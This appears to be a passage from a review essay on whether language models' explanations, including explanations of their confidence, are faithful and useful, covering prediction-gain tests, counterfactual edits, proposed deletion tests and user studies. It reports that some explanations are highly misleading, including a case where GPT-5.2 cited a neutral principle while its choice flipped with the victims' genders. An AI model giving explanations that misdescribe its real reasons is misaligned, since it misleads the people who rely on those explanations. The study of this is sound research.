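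Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a less demanding test. One model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without it. If a is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

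$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

The gain from explanations is the share of errors they prevent. If they raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they prevent 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain information specific to the model.

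Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But when the genders were swapped, it swerved into the men.

The two results are compatible. A model may be able to report that a patient's age affects its prediction but not the age at which the prediction would change. Its explanation would then help an observer predict its answers in many cases, but the model would fail to identify the smallest change that alters its prediction. The gain also measures only how much an explanation helps with prediction. As Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed, an explanation can help people predict a model while misdescribing how it works.

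*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models were better at editing film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. Across ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the share of edits that worked had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. However, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues found consistent improvement with size in one model family but no clear trend among commercial models.

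The tasks may explain some of this. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review would change almost any competent classifier's answer, so a larger model can succeed by reading and editing better, without knowing more about itself. Testing each model's edits on the other models would help separate these skills from self-knowledge. If a large model's edits changed the other models' classifications as often as its own, its success wouldn't be evidence of self-knowledge.

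Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking for reasons first can make explanations less faithful while making them look better to people. When models had to identify the key words before editing them, their edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they flipped the classification less often.

### Editing out the reason

These findings apply only partly to explanations of confidence. They suggest that a model's explanation may identify relevant parts of the input but get their importance wrong, and that even a convincing reason needs checking. But a model could explain its answers well and its confidence badly, because the two may come from different computations. For example, "Canberra was purpose-built as the capital" is a good reason for the answer but doesn't explain why the confidence is 70% rather than 95%.

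The prediction test could be adapted by asking an observer to predict the model's confidence on related questions, with and without its explanation. The score would be the relative reduction in squared error. If explanations cut the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.03, the score would be 25%.

A more direct test is to remove the stated reason from the model's input. Suppose a model reads several passages, answers "Canberra" with 70% confidence, and explains that it isn't more confident because one passage says Parliament first met in Melbourne. A researcher would delete the mention of Melbourne, leaving only the date of the first meeting. If the explanation is right, the model's confidence in "Canberra" should rise.

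The researcher should put the edited passages in a new conversation that doesn't contain the explanation, because otherwise the model may stay consistent with what it wrote. They should also supply the answer "Canberra" each time, since removing evidence could change the answer, and then the two confidences wouldn't be comparable. They have to measure the same kind of confidence before and after the edit, because a reason for a stated 70% may not affect the token probabilities.

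Any edit might change confidence a little, so the test needs a control edit that removes a similar detail that the explanation didn't mention. The score for one reason is then

$$E = d\,(c_{\text{reason}} - c_{\text{control}})$$

where each c is the average confidence over repeated runs after that edit, and d is 1 if removing the reason should raise confidence and −1 if it should lower it. If confidence is 0.82 without Melbourne and 0.73 after the control edit, the score is 0.09. A negative score would mean that the explanation had the direction wrong, which the test for CLUE can't detect. The deletion tests for attributions are similar, but they don't check a claim that the model itself has made.

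A second comparison would show whether asking the model to explain its confidence adds anything. Researchers could give another model the same question, passages, answer and confidence, and have it predict the reason for that confidence. If editing out the predicted reasons changes the first model's confidence as much as editing out the reasons it gave itself, its explanation may be no more than a sensible reading of the passages.

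Herrewijnen and colleagues raise several objections to tests that edit the input. Models can give different outputs to the same prompt, and even a missing comma can change a response. Repeating each test and wording each edit in several ways should deal with most of this. They also point out that a model may ignore the passages and rely on what it learned in training, but that would be a finding rather than a flaw in the test. If the model's explanation cites the passage about Melbourne as the reason for its confidence, but its confidence stays the same when that passage is removed, the explanation is probably wrong.

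The one exception is when two passages mention Melbourne. Either could be enough to lower confidence, so removing only one would have no effect. The researcher can check by removing both, or by adding the sentence about Melbourne to passages that don't mention it.

Some of the reasons a model gives for its confidence don't refer to anything in the text. If a model says that it doesn't know much about Australian history, we can't test that reason by deleting words. Adding reliable information about Australian history should raise the model's confidence if the reason is right, but would probably raise it even if the reason is wrong. Testing reasons like this requires experiments on the model's internal activations.

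The test would suit CLUE well, because its explanations identify exact words and whether they raise or lower certainty. In the windmill example, a researcher could replace the quoted claim with "No, a professor didn't say this" and check whether the system becomes more certain that the claim is false.

### What readers do with explanations

A faithful explanation may not help anyone. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes both faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. When the explanation is of a model's confidence, the main goal is to rely on the model's right answers and not on its wrong ones.

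In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

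Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at judging which answers were correct. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest responses had about nine and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The average AUROC was 0.54 for readers of long explanations and 0.57 for readers of the short phrases, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between them.

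Matching the phrases to the model's real confidence did help. The researchers tested this by reanalyzing their existing data, keeping only the ratings where the wording a person had seen happened to fit the model's probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers. But knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a reader which answer is right, and in the multiple-choice experiments, where people also had to answer the questions, their own answers didn't improve. People kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model had been right in 39% of them.

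Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations of uncertainty lead to better decisions. They recruited 208 members of the public, not professional fact-checkers, and gave each person eight claims with a system's verdict, its certainty and two pieces of evidence. One group also saw explanations from CLUE that the researchers had lightly edited. Another also saw explanations of the verdict, and a third saw only an added sentence restating the verdict and certainty. People could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research.

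| | CLUE explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but explanations had no significant effect on how often they used the verdict. The three groups made good decisions 70%, 68% and 69% of the time, where a good decision means using a right verdict or questioning a wrong one. People used wrong verdicts less often with CLUE, which could be a real but small benefit, since the study had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones.

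Readers reported relying on the evidence in 68% of decisions, more than on anything else. People who had explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations seem to have replaced some checking of the evidence. That saves time if the explanation is accurate, but makes an inaccurate one harder to catch. Some readers judged the evidence by superficial signs, trusting passages more when they contained statistics even though the study didn't reveal any sources.

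The study wasn't a fair test of explaining calibrated confidence, because the researchers balanced the claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty. The certainty score therefore contained no information about correctness, and even a perfect explanation of it couldn't have helped people use the score to judge whether a verdict was right. Readers still followed it, using 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. They may also have misread it. The system called the windmill claim false with 31% certainty. That score came from the entropy and wasn't the verdict's probability, which was at least 50% if the system chose the likelier of two verdicts. A reader could easily have taken the 31% to mean that the claim was probably true.

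Professionals may need different explanations from lay readers. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports that fact-checkers want explanations that they can verify and replicate and that cover uncertainty and missing information, even if that makes them longer. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot a flaw in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing, so ratings from the public are weak evidence of how experts would use it.

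Readers with relevant knowledge could gain the most from a faithful reason, because they can correct the model's confidence as well as follow it. Suppose the model gives an answer 70% and cites a passage about Melbourne as the reason for doubt. Someone who knows that Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927 can dismiss that reason and be more than 70% confident in the answer. But if the passage never lowered the model's confidence, the reader who makes this correction will end up too confident.
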